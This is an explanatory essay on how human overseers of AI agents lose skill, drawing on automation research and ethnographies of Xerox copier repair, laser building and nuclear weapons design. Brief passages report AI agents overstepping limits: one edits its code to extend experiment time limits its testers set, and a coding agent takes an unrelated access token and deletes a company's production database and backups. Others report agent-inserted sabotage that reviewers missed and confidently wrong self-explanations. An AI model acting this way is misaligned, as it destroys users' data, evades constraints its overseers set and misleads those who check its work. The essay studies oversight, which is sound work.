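# What studies of repair work teach about keeping overseers of AI agents competent

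## Why does overseeing AI agents call for skills that the job itself wears away?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans how to reach a goal and uses tools to carry out the plan over many steps, without a person directing each one. Companies now use agents to write software, analyse data and process paperwork. Overseers, the people responsible for the results, have to notice an agent's mistakes, work out why they happened, and fix them. That takes knowledge of the underlying work, which people have mostly gained by doing it, and agents now do much of that work. Automation researchers described this problem decades ago in industrial control rooms and cockpits. Research on people who repair machines is also relevant because their work depends on diagnosis, which means working out what is wrong and why, as distinct from noticing that something is wrong.

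### What an agent does, and what its overseer does

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as software that decides for itself how to achieve what the user wants, whereas older software followed a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. In the paper's example, an agent processes photos of receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, categorises the expense and submits it through the company's system. If the system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may find that it does not have the cap amount, ask whether it may fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, work the policy into its plan and continue.

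In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe the user of an AI agent as delegating discretion, the judgement about which procedure to follow, as well as routine work. They call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent did the goal-plan-execution gap. A model can misread the goal, or it can plan sensibly and then fail when it uses a tool. One of their examples is the AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Its testers had set time limits on experiments. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have shortened the run. Someone who read only the final result could easily have missed that.

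*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. For agents, this means approving plans and permissions beforehand, monitoring the run, auditing the result, and taking over when the agent cannot recover.

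People do these jobs unevenly. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025 and found that they rarely watched an agent in real time. The developers mostly talked about reviewing work afterward. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that they could work this way because they assigned small tasks that finished quickly, which would no longer be the case with longer-running agents. Twelve of the 17 worked at one large technology company, so the pattern may not be general. Anthropic acknowledges that users also sometimes tune out repeated permission prompts, and its answer is to let them approve a whole plan at the start. This reduces the number of approvals, but each one arguably requires more expertise, since the user has to foresee where the plan will go wrong.

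Taking over is the rarest of these jobs and the one that leaves the least room for error. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, describes an incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent on a routine task hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. The deletion erased the company's production database and its backups. Thirty hours later, the founder was still working to restore service.

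PocketOS is also close to the case that matters most for what follows, a small team in which a handful of overseers are responsible for many agents. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers at a Microsoft research organisation and found that running three sessions at once was the most common arrangement. Personal maximums were mostly between three and eight, though one developer described sending small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. Even at these numbers, developers missed agents that had stalled and lost track of which session was working on which feature. Doerrfeld (2026), in *One engineer, 50 agents*, quotes an engineering director at Amazon's cloud division who puts the number at up to 50 agents for one engineer. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced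 a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but software can check every step of a formal proof, which isn't possible for most work.

At these ratios, each overseer tends to cover an area alone. If the only person who understands the billing system leaves, nobody can tell whether an agent's repair to it is sound. Better tools may not help much with this. Long and colleagues also built a dashboard for supervising parallel agents and tested it with 16 developers on short coding tasks. Throughput rose by 63%, and developers handled an average of one more agent at peak, but they reported no significant gain in their sense of control or their success at redirecting agents.

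### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of why such a job undermines itself is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which concerns industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. It describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", an arbitrary collection from which automation has removed the easy parts. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, calls someone more experienced or takes over.

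Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use. Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a process from one level to another. Experienced operators make a few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new value, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct, so the output oscillates. An experienced operator who has spent a long time watching a machine do the job may now perform like an inexperienced one. Operators take over when something has gone wrong and unusual actions are necessary, so they need more skill than ordinary running required, even though they now have less than they once did.

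Knowledge also depends on use, for two reasons. People find it harder to recall what they rarely use (Bainbridge's example is a subject last studied for a school examination). And working knowledge of a process develops only through use, with feedback on whether one's ideas about it were right. Classroom teaching without practical exercises gives people facts they will probably not understand well or remember for long. Former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of 1983, and Bainbridge reports a concern that those plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. An organisation can therefore automate, see no harm for years, and conclude that oversight works, when it is relying on skills it will lose as the former manual operators leave.

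Bainbridge also argues that the operator cannot simply watch and raise the alarm. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention on a source where almost nothing happens for only about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, and then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem is that the plant's owners installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so a person cannot check each decision as it is made. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and may lack the knowledge to do even that.

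The best automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. They hardly ever fail, so their operators don't get the practice that frequent alarms would give them during an ordinary shift. Operators seem to have noticed the lack of practice themselves. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

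Bainbridge based this argument on the laboratory and industrial studies of the time and did not measure how fast skill disappears. The argument has held up. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three domains that depend heavily on technology and concluded that the ironies remained even though machines had become faster and more reliable. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents, summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer", and propose a range of countermeasures. They describe the evidence on agents as still emerging.

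Some parts of Bainbridge's argument apply to coding agents better than others. Much of Bainbridge's concern was time pressure, since a chemical reaction continues while the operator thinks. People can often pause a coding agent, and Bainbridge granted that humans can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. Fine motor skill also hardly matters. But the point about knowledge applies almost unchanged, and the monitoring problem is probably worse. Long and colleagues cite estimates that agents produce 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person can read 20 to 40. An overseer can at least ask an agent to explain itself, which operators couldn't do with the plant controllers of 1983. But one developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed estimated that the agent's explanations of its own reasons were wrong about 10% of the time, though delivered with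 full confidence.

These skills can decline even when no one is careless. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that foresees the skill loss and weighs it properly. As its automated checker improves, an extra unit of human skill prevents fewer errors on ordinary days, so the organisation rationally pays for less skill and has less to draw on when the checker fails.

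### Four troubles that look alike

Overseers sometimes miss faults because automation has made them rusty. People tend to give this explanation, but a miss can also have three other causes, which need different treatment.

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through lack of use. The closest to direct evidence of it comes from colonoscopy. Gan and Gan cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who found that after clinics introduced AI to help spot adenomas (growths that can become cancerous), the detection rate in procedures done without the AI fell by six percentage points. The study was observational, so changes in effort or in the mix of patients may explain part of the drop.

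In *never-skilling*, a person never learns a skill because automation has taken over the work that teaches it. For example, a developer who joins a team after agents have taken over debugging might approve their fixes for two years without ever tracing a fault alone. Bainbridge's later generations are in the same position. Veterans can also end up in this position. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a report on the hazards of multi-agent systems, notes that agents let people work outside their own field, where they may be unable to oversee the work they have commissioned.

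In the *out-of-the-loop problem*, people keep their skills but have a poor grasp of the current situation because the automation has been handling it. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly doesn't get that time. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues knew how to make a tiny change, something like a font size, but first spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the code because an agent had written it.

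*Automation bias* means trusting an automated system when its output is wrong or when it fails to flag a problem. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than 100 developers worked alongside coding agents, and 94% failed to detect sabotage that the agent had inserted, most often because they reviewed the code only minimally. Many of them may have been able to find the problem had they looked. Gan and Gan summarise research finding that experts are also prone to this bias and that training or instructions have not prevented it.

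So a team that responds to every missed fault with a refresher course will sometimes waste its time. Practice may help a doctor who has become worse at spotting problems, but the developer with the font needed a good record of what the agent had done. A team can roughly tell these cases apart by giving the overseer a similar fault, with the agent's verdict hidden and plenty of time to study the background. If the overseer finds the fault, they still have the skill and missed the first one because they deferred to the agent or had lost context. If they don't find it, only an earlier test result can show whether they ever could.

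### Why look at repair workers?

Tests of that kind show whether someone can find a fault, but little about how people become good at it or what they do on an ordinary working day to stay good. To learn that, a researcher has to watch them work. In an ethnography, an observer spends weeks or months with a group of people and records what they do and say. This shows how work gets done, which often differs from the manual and from what people report when asked. Passi and Singh, who did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, point out that researchers may write in a published paper only that they "removed outliers". That phrase can hide a string of judgements about which measurements counted as errors and how much variation the result could tolerate. Interviews recover some of this, but people leave out what they no longer notice themselves doing.

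An ethnographer who observes one workplace, often chosen because it granted access, cannot say how common a practice is elsewhere. Observation alone also cannot establish causes. If the technicians who swap stories over lunch are also the best at diagnosis, they may have learned from the stories, or good diagnosticians may have more stories to tell. Establishing frequency and cause requires counts and comparison groups, which ethnographies usually lack.

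Even so, repair work is a useful comparison. The usual comparison in research on automation is with pilots and plant operators, who sit with a running system and have to keep it running. Repair workers, such as the photocopier technicians whom the anthropologist Julian Orr followed, arrive after a customer's machine has failed. They did not build it or see it fail, and they have to reconstruct what happened from the traces it left and from what people nearby can remember. The founder of PocketOS was doing much the same kind of work thirty hours into restoring a database that an agent had deleted.

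## What did ethnographers find when they followed repair technicians?

The best-known study of this kind of reconstruction is Julian Orr's *Talking about Machines* (1996), an ethnography of the technicians who serviced Xerox photocopiers in the 1980s. Orr found that technicians solved the hard faults largely by talking with customers and, above all, with one another. He also found that much of what they knew about the machines was not in the manual, although managers at Xerox thought a technician could repair a copier by following it.

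### The technicians and their machine

Stewart Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* retells Orr's study of Xerox field technicians, drawing on writings by Orr and his colleagues. Orr had learned his technical skills in the military, and in 1979 he joined Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) to support two experimental machines. By 1984 he was studying the technicians. Before he followed them on calls, he took three weeks of Xerox's training on the copier they mainly serviced, the Xerox 1075. He could then follow their talk, which was full of part names and error codes, and they could treat him as a colleague.

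The 1075 was a medium-sized copier that went on sale in 1982 for $55,000. It made 70 copies a minute, ran its own diagnostic checks and kept logs of errors and use. Xerox had designed it for fewer than 40,000 copies a month, but some customers needed six or seven times that many, and unexpected problems soon appeared. *Semantics of Procedures* (Moran, Russell and colleagues, 1988), a report for the US Army from a PARC team that included Orr, explains that the copier also regulated itself. Every 50 copies, a microprocessor used readings from a test patch to decide whether to adjust the toner level and the electrical charges. This sometimes interfered with repairs, because technicians who weren't used to it tried to set the charges by hand.

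Each technician looked after a particular group of customers and belonged to a regional team that shared responsibility for its calls. Half of them had studied technical subjects at junior colleges, a fifth had learned their skills in the military, and nearly all had grown up tinkering. They also had years of experience with the Xerox 4000, a notoriously unreliable copier from 1970. Orr thought they had learned to be resourceful and to pool what they knew by working on the 4000. So they already had practical skill and a habit of sharing knowledge when they started on the 1075, while a newly formed team may have neither.

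Orr described the work as "a continuous, highly skilled improvisation" involving technician, customer and machine. Customers mattered because about half of the problems came from how people used the copiers, and the technicians had a saying, "Don't fix the machine, fix the customer." Someone might load paper with the curl facing the wrong way, or buy toner made for another model. Toner for some other machines carried the opposite electrical charge, so the 1075 could not pick it up properly.

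Technicians also needed customers as witnesses. The customer had been in the room when the copier failed and might have heard an odd noise or seen where the paper stopped. Technicians taught customers what to look for and which words to use to describe it, which took time and tact. Orr noticed that technicians worried more about a colleague upsetting their customers than about what the colleague might do to a machine, and he suggested that the machine might be easier to fix.

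### How a diagnosis came together

On a difficult call, a technician might know many facts that did not add up: the customer's complaint, the error log, the state of the copies, and what the technician could hear and feel. Geiger notes in *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr*, a review of the book, that technicians did most of their diagnosis by sound and feel, and that such skills are hard to convey in writing. For Orr, diagnosis meant working all these facts into one coherent account of what had happened inside the machine.

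One technician began a call by going through the wastebasket. People keep good copies and throw away bad ones, so the basket held a sample of the machine's failures. The technician looked for what the bad copies had in common and concluded that the fault was not the one the customer had reported.

To work out what caused a bad copy, a technician needs some idea of how a copier works. The 1075 puts an electrical charge on a light-sensitive belt and projects an image of the original onto it. Light from the original's blank areas drains the charge where it hits the belt. Toner, a black plastic powder, sticks to the areas that are still charged. The belt then passes the toner to the paper, where a hot roller melts it in.

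Moran and colleagues explain that copies smear when the belt and the paper move at different speeds. The technician can look at the toner image on the belt, and if it is clean, the smear must have occurred as the toner moved to the paper. If the image on the page is also stretched more on one side than the other, the paper has slipped, and the technician would suspect the mechanism that presses it against the belt. Someone who didn't understand this process could tell from the same copy only that it was bad.

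The technicians did not need a complete picture. Moran and colleagues summarise an earlier paper by Orr, who found that the technicians had a fairly weak grasp of theory and supplemented it with their own experience and their colleagues' anecdotes. In Orr's view, expertise was mainly the ability to fit facts, test results and events together.

The PARC team interviewed two trainers with long field experience who diagnosed faults differently. One moved quickly from the symptoms to a set of possible faults and tested them. The other spent longer pinning down the symptoms and then tested a much smaller set. Both methods worked very well, but an examiner who gave marks for following a fixed sequence of steps would probably have marked one of the trainers down.

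Technicians usually worked alone, but they liked to bring in a colleague on hard faults. The PARC team's anthropologist taped two of them working on a copier that kept logging one of four error codes, apparently at random. One technician said a single recurring code would have given them a place to start, and asked what the four had in common. They considered whether the five-volt supply line was dropping out, perhaps because of a bad connection. At another point the first technician described the machine clicking and logging 20 or 30 errors. The second said this meant a power problem, because a power distribution fault would produce errors "clear across the board". The first agreed that this was exactly what was happening.

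In most of the hard diagnoses Orr observed, technicians reinterpreted facts they already had, then ran new tests to follow up the new interpretation. A colleague helped by suggesting what the facts might mean, bringing a second point of view and knowledge of past faults to compare with the present one.

Some faults came and went, so a copier that ran well after a repair might simply not have failed again yet. In these cases, according to Moran and colleagues, the completeness of the technician's explanation was often the only "proof" that the repair had worked. This proof is fairly weak, since an explanation can account for everything known so far and still be wrong. But a technician who had worked out an explanation could at least revise it if the fault came back.

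### The E053 fault

After solving a hard fault, technicians told their colleagues how they had done it. Orr called these accounts war stories. They were never about routine repairs, and they were very short, because technicians considered it bad manners to tell colleagues what they already knew. If a listener looked confused, the teller filled in the detail.

Orr recorded one such story word for word, and Brand explains what the technicians would have understood by it. The story is about the 1075 copier's four dicorotrons. Each is a high-voltage wire in a grounded housing, and together they control the electrical charges that move toner onto the belt and then onto the paper. In earlier machines, a short in a dicorotron could burn out a circuit board called the XER board, so Xerox introduced a new board that survived the short.

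The new board made the original fault harder to find. A short now tripped a safety cut-out in the low-voltage power supply. The copier ran for about two cycles, shut down, and displayed the code E053 when it restarted. E053 indicated a tripped circuit breaker, which many faults could cause. For that code, the manual listed components to replace, but not dicorotrons. Technicians could spend hours fitting new parts while the copier kept crashing.

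The man telling the story had spent four hours on one of these machines with a colleague named Weber. They kept running the copier until it failed, and eventually it displayed a second code, F066, along with E053. F066 appeared only now and then, so it was easy to dismiss as a glitch, but the manual's entry for it led straight to the dicorotrons. The two men checked them, found a dead one and replaced it, and the copier ran fine.

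The manual did contain the answer, but under a code that most technicians with this fault would not see. The story connected the two codes. Anyone who remembered it knew that a shorted dicorotron looked different on machines with the new board, and that F066 might not appear even when a dicorotron was the cause. They also knew to keep running the copier until F066 came up, even though it kept crashing. Because the teller had explained the mechanism, a listener could reason from it if a slightly different fault turned up later.

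Orr and Crowfoot, in a paper about a later trial of two-way radios among technicians in Denver, describe war stories as a memory the community keeps for members who were not there. Technicians also told these stories in the middle of a diagnosis. *Reproducing Knowledge* (Cox, 2007) quotes Orr's explanation that when the facts did not add up, stories about similar faults were a way of "pushing the facts around". Listeners gave weight to a story because they knew the teller and how good the teller was.

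Technicians also gained from telling these stories. A technician working alone could get credit for a brilliant diagnosis only by talking about it, because nobody else had seen it. And because the team shared its service calls, everyone benefited when a colleague learned something. These incentives helped spread knowledge, but they probably also skewed it. People are more eager to describe faults they solved than faults they couldn't, and a respected technician's mistaken explanation could spread as widely as a correct one. Orr's method could not show how often a war story misled someone.

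### Schematics, decision trees and spare parts

For faults, the manual uses directive documentation, instructions that tell a technician what to do at each step without explaining how the machine works. Xerox adopted it after the Vietnam War, when the supply of military-trained technicians ran out and the company planned to hire less skilled people. Xerox soon dropped the hiring plan but kept the documentation.

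The 1075's manual centred on a set of Fault Isolation Procedures. Moran and colleagues found that each one was a decision tree, in which the result of a test led to another test, a repair or a different procedure. The manual's writers gave no reason for sending the technician from one procedure to the next, and they assumed that the machine had only one fault at a time.

Experienced technicians did not follow these decision trees as the writers intended. They skimmed the tests or endpoints for likely faults and tested those, or they skipped the procedures and used only the schematics, which show how the machine's electrical and mechanical systems connect. A technician can use a schematic to trace a chain of cause and effect that the person who drew it never thought of, whereas a decision tree covers only the faults its writer foresaw. When technicians did follow a tree, they tried to work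 out what each test was for. Colleagues might look down on someone who relied on the procedures. Some technicians kept private notes alongside the official manual.

Moran and colleagues accept that decision trees may help inexperienced technicians, and a novice who has no idea where to look presumably does better with one. But Xerox's procedures were so complicated that its service courses mainly aimed to teach trainees to use the documentation. Trainees also received a surprisingly detailed text on how the copier worked, but it did not explain how to use this knowledge in diagnosis, and the instructors did not test them on it.

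Xerox once had some of the knowledge that its manual lacked. Its engineers analysed how parts could fail, what symptoms each failure would produce and how to diagnose it. Moran and colleagues found that people often discarded this information at the next stage of a machine's development. The technicians may have worked out some things over lunch that Xerox's engineers had known years earlier.

Paul Larsen, a Xerox trainer, tried a different kind of documentation for a smaller copier, the 3300, which fitted on two large sheets. The first sheet had cross-referenced drawings of the copying process, the mechanical parts and the electrical system. The second was a guide to copy defects, with a suggested order of checks for each. Technicians could see the whole order at once, so they could change it without losing their place. Larsen assumed that they already knew how to test a part, but his guide,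 like the official procedures, left out the reasons for the order of the checks.

When neither the manual nor their own reasoning helped, technicians sometimes fitted new parts until the fault went away. They called this shotgunning and disliked it, although they preferred it to leaving a customer with a broken copier. It could be very expensive. For one problem, the manual advised replacing every circuit board in the machine, which no technician would do. But their main complaint was that they learned nothing from it. Because they did not know what had gone wrong, they could not prevent it from happening again, tell their colleagues a story about it, or explain it to the customer. Orr found that technicians cared about giving customers an explanation because it showed that they had handled the problem professionally.

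The customer had a working copier either way, but a technician can fix a machine without becoming better prepared for the next repair. The same can happen to an overseer who accepts an AI agent's fix without finding out why it worked.

### Confused users and a repair market in Kampala

Orr's colleague Lucy Suchman studied the same machines from the user's side. In 1983 she filmed people at PARC trying to use the Xerox 8200, a copier that was supposed to be easy to operate. In one video, Ronald Kaplan, a leading computational linguist, and Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, spend more than an hour and a half failing to copy an article. When a PARC manager played the video at headquarters, an angry executive asked whether the manager had found the two men on the loading dock.

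In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) argues that the meaning of an instruction depends on the situation in which someone follows it, and that no one can spell out every situation in advance. Her argument helps explain why technicians had so much trouble with decision trees. An instruction might be clear to its writer, but the technician still had to judge whether the machine was in the state the writer had in mind. The video also suggests that general intelligence is a poor substitute for familiarity with a particular machine, although this evidence is anecdotal because it shows only two people at one copier.

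Orr thought the technicians were held together as an *occupational community*, a term he borrowed from the organisational researchers John Van Maanen and Stephen Barley. It means people in the same line of work who seek one another's company and whose work leads them to think alike. Later writers usually call the technicians a "community of practice", but Cox points out that Orr did not use that phrase, and thinks Orr was right to keep the two ideas separate. Having the same job and training made the technicians a community wherever they were based. If Cox is right, people seated together would also need to do similar work to swap useful stories.

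Steven Jackson, who wrote the 2014 essay *Rethinking Repair*, is one of a group of researchers who study repair well beyond large companies. *Exchange, obligation, accountability* (2026), by Mwesigwa and Jackson, draws on fieldwork done between 2022 and 2024 among people who repair phones and computers in central Kampala, Uganda. No manufacturer employs these repairers or organises them into teams. Some specialise in difficult jobs such as motherboard repair, others do mid-range work, and the least skilled mostly replace screens and batteries. They learn the trade through long informal apprenticeships, usually with someone better established.

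Much of what Orr saw at Xerox also happens in Kampala. In one small shop, a specialist named Daliwo repaired an iPhone motherboard under a microscope, with schematics open on an old laptop. While he worked, people kept coming in for help. He tested a dead phone of another make for free. He explained to someone how to use a device that copies data between memory chips, suggested cleaning the chip when the copying failed, and later called to ask whether it had worked. He had learned motherboard repair from Muki, who worked beside him. Lunch-table talk at Xerox and open shops in Kampala both gave less experienced people access to an expert in the middle of real work. Mwesigwa and Jackson add that sharing across ranks causes tension.

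They are also more candid than Orr's admirers tend to be about what repairers tell their customers. In one transaction, a repairer bought a phone screen for 70,000 shillings (about $19), told the client it cost 150,000, and charged another 20,000 for labour. The client, who had first heard a price of 200,000, went away satisfied. Xerox technicians didn't set prices this way, so they had less reason to mislead customers about the cost of a repair. But customers in both places could not check the explanation they were given, and a convincing one can win their trust whether or not it is accurate.

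### One company and one observer

Orr studied one trade at one company, Xerox, which also employed him. His account criticized Xerox, and many people at headquarters resented it. He seems more likely to have been biased toward the technicians than toward the company, since he had done similar work and admired how they did it. The anthropologist who taped the two technicians was also a former technician and sometimes joined in the troubleshooting, so the recordings don't show them working entirely on their own.

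John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who also worked at PARC, used Orr's data in an influential early paper on communities of practice. Cox compares the later accounts of Orr's study with his book and argues that they changed the story. Orr had described knowledge as spoken, local and shared, with customers as a large part of it. The later accounts described it as something a company could store in a database, and Cox connects this change to Xerox's need to reinvent its image and sell products. Brown and Duguid's claim that a quick breakfast can be worth hours of training comes from this later literature. It summarises what Orr saw, but he had no comparison group to test it.

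Managers at headquarters read the same study and concluded that technicians were wasting time on conversation. Orr could not prove them wrong, because his observations showed that technicians solved particular faults by talking, but not how many hours of talk it took or whether better training would have cost less. Xerox got some figures on the value of shared knowledge only later, when it tested Eureka, a database of technicians' tips.

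Other readers have complained about what Orr left out. *Organization Studies* devoted a special issue to the book in 2006, and Rawls notes that contributors criticised him for not dealing with "the organization". A former computer field engineer, in *Memories of my days as a Field Engineer* (2026), enjoyed the book but thought its focus on the social side of the job overlooked some of the technical reasons it was so difficult. That criticism is a fair warning against treating diagnosis as mainly a matter of good conversation. Both the man who told the E053 story and anyone who hoped to learn from it had to know what a power supply interlock was.

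In his reply, *Ten Years of Talking About Machines*, Orr (2006) likewise argues that the technicians' learning, stories and community all came from the work and cannot be understood apart from it. A company that wanted the same results could easily copy the shared lunches, but the technicians had something to talk about at lunch because they had spent the morning repairing copiers.

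## How much of an expert's knowledge can be written down?

Xerox's manual left out much of what its technicians knew. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, argued that people know more than they can tell, which is a reason to expect that no manual, however good, will ever be complete. He used the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that people use but have not put into words, and in some cases cannot. The usual example is riding a bicycle, because hardly anyone who can ride one can explain how they do it.

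To decide what to put in its records, a team needs more than Polanyi's claim. It needs to know which knowledge can't be written down and which nobody has written down yet. Sociologists examined this distinction in studies of laser builders and bomb designers, and Xerox tested it more or less by accident when it built a database of repair tips from its technicians.

### Collins and the laser that wouldn't work

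Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds by what keeps people from writing it down. Chicago Reference's summary of his 2010 book describes *relational* tacit knowledge as what people could describe if someone put in the effort. They may be keeping it secret, or they may assume everyone knows it or not realise it matters. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is physical ability that people have but can't explain, such as balancing on a bicycle.

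*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a group. Taber (2013), reviewing the book in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, explains that Collins places this knowledge in society, whose members' brains connect somewhat as neurons do within a single brain. An individual gets access to it by taking part. Someone who balances perfectly on a bicycle still has to learn how drivers in a particular city behave at junctions, and has to relearn this if their habits change.

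Collins started from a case in which the missing knowledge turned out to be quite simple. He recalls that his first paper, published in 1974, described how scientists learned to build the TEA laser, a new kind of carbon dioxide laser. A laboratory in Quebec had built the original, and others tried to copy it. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins says that everyone who worked only from written articles failed, ending up with something that looked like a laser but did not produce a beam.

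The cause was the length of the wire between a capacitor and the laser's top electrode. A circuit diagram shows that the two are connected, but not how far apart they should be. The capacitor was big and heavy, so people working from the diagram stood it on the bench and ran a long wire up to the electrode. A longer wire has more inductance, which slows a sudden rush of current, and the laser needed the current to rise quickly. People who had visited a working laboratory built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

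This can happen even when nobody is hiding anything. Collins (2001) describes "unrecognized knowledge", which a visitor can pick up from a host as a habit without either of them realising that they have shared anything important. People can explain much of it later, as they understand the field better. An article can now explain the point about the lead in one sentence, but nobody could have written that sentence before someone knew that the length mattered. Explaining a skill can also be slow, even when experts are willing to do it. Commoncog, a blog on expertise, notes that researchers who study how experts make decisions in real settings often need weeks or months to put one skill into words.

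Collins's scheme fits the Xerox technicians fairly well. The link between two error codes in the E053 story was relational knowledge, since the manual could have stated it in a line or two. Diagnosis by sound and feel was largely somatic. Telling a particular office manager, without giving offence, that the staff were loading the paper wrongly took a lot of collective knowledge. Most skilled work mixes all three, and people often can't tell which parts of their own skill they could explain until they try. That is a reason to try, because a team that decides too early that its expertise can't be written down will lose many facts, such as those about wiring, that it could have recorded in a sentence each.

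### What happens when a community stops practising

If records held everything that mattered, a group of experts could stop work for thirty years and their successors could start again from the files. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi examined whether this is true of nuclear weapons design, where the basic physics is public and governments have kept extensive documents. Their 1995 study, a chapter in MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines*, draws on the history of weapons programmes and interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories.

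The physicists who planned the first atomic bomb expected designing it to be a small job. In autumn 1942, they first planned for 43 people at the Los Alamos laboratory. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much of it came from tasks that had looked like simple practical matters. For example, the staff had assumed they could buy a gun from the military to fire two pieces of uranium together. No existing gun that an aircraft could carry was fast enough, so they had to design one.

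Countries that copied the atomic bomb didn't save much time. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of their study, describes how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Soviet physicists took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the original project. They also had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so a lack of tacit knowledge wasn't the only cause of the delay. Britain is arguably better evidence, because several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. It still took longer than the original project and arrived at a noticeably different design. Each of those scientists knew only part of a job spread across a large organisation.

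By the 1980s nuclear weapons designers had computer programs, which they called codes, of up to a million lines. The codes left out some of the physics, and designers adjusted them to fit the results of nuclear tests. They considered a prediction pretty good if the measured explosive yield came within 25% of it. Experienced designers judged which parts of a code to trust and whether a scratch on a component mattered. One told MacKenzie and Spinardi about trying to write this knowledge down in a classified textbook and giving up because "It's too dynamic." New designers with a suitable physics background took about five years to become useful, and learned mostly by working beside senior ones.

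The United States had already gone without practice for three years from 1958, when it voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons. Some senior staff left towards the end of the pause. Retired designers recalled people relying more on the codes, and said that younger colleagues "really believe them if the old timers have left." After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons, which cast doubt on many of those already in service. The codes had not got worse during the pause, but nobody was getting the test results that would have shown their errors.

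Some of this testimony came from people who were campaigning against a test ban and had an interest in making their judgement sound irreplaceable. They also worked on highly refined designs, where small errors matter more than in a crude bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a later group could build a crude bomb quite quickly, and that knowing a bomb is possible makes it easier to build one again. They conclude that people would have to reinvent much of the craft after a long gap, and the evidence supports that better than the stronger claim that the craft would vanish.

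American nuclear testing ended in September 1992, and the laboratories tried hard to keep what their staff knew. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), by an anthropologist who spent six years at Los Alamos, describes the attempts. Staff scanned old drawings and reports into electronic archives. At Sandia, a sister laboratory, they filmed groups of veterans talking about past projects and indexed the transcripts so others could search them. One retiree, who said "This is all in my head," annotated data from a 1980s test because many things could affect the quality of the data and a reader without test experience wouldn't know to allow for them.

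The anthropologist doubted that archives would do much good. A memo written during preparations for a test made sense to the people doing that work, but later readers have to interpret it without having taken part. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* gives a more hopeful account of training, such as a two-year programme at Los Alamos in which novice designers wrote a thesis and defended it before senior ones. The lecturers mixed technical lessons with stories of colleagues' successes and embarrassing failures, much as the Xerox technicians did over lunch.

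Nearly fifteen years after the last American nuclear test, many of the most experienced designers had left, but nobody had openly challenged the arsenal's credibility. This is some evidence against the gloomier predictions from 1995. But without tests, outsiders can see only that people still trust the laboratories, and the laboratories were also confident during the testing pause that began in 1958.

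### Eureka

The Xerox technicians never stopped practising, so their case is a cleaner test of how much working experts can write down. Researchers at PARC first spent several years on an expert system, a program that reasons from stored knowledge about a subject, to help technicians diagnose faults. In 1991 they showed it to some technicians, who called it ingenious but said it wouldn't be much use. It covered only common faults that they all knew how to fix.

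*Communal knowledge sharing* (Whalen and Bobrow, 2011) gives the builders' account. The program covered problems that were already documented, but technicians wanted help with problems that had no standard solution. They often invented solutions to those themselves and told the others in their group. So the team stopped trying to make the program the expert and built Eureka, a system for sharing the technicians' own solutions.

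A technician who had worked out a new fix wrote it up as a tip that gave the problem, cause and solution. A local expert helped refine it. Other technicians and engineers then reviewed it, removed duplicates and settled disputes before it went into the database. Brand reproduces one tip about a copier that kept jamming on coated paper and displayed a message that the paper was too narrow. The cause was that very flat or wrongly curled sheets fed in at an angle. The solution was to load the paper with the curl facing down, "Contrary to what we have been taught", and to show the customer how to check for curl. The tip's author gave a name and employee number for questions.

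Unlike the official fault procedures, the tip gave a cause. A technician who knew the sheet was feeding at an angle could reason about a similar jam with different paper.

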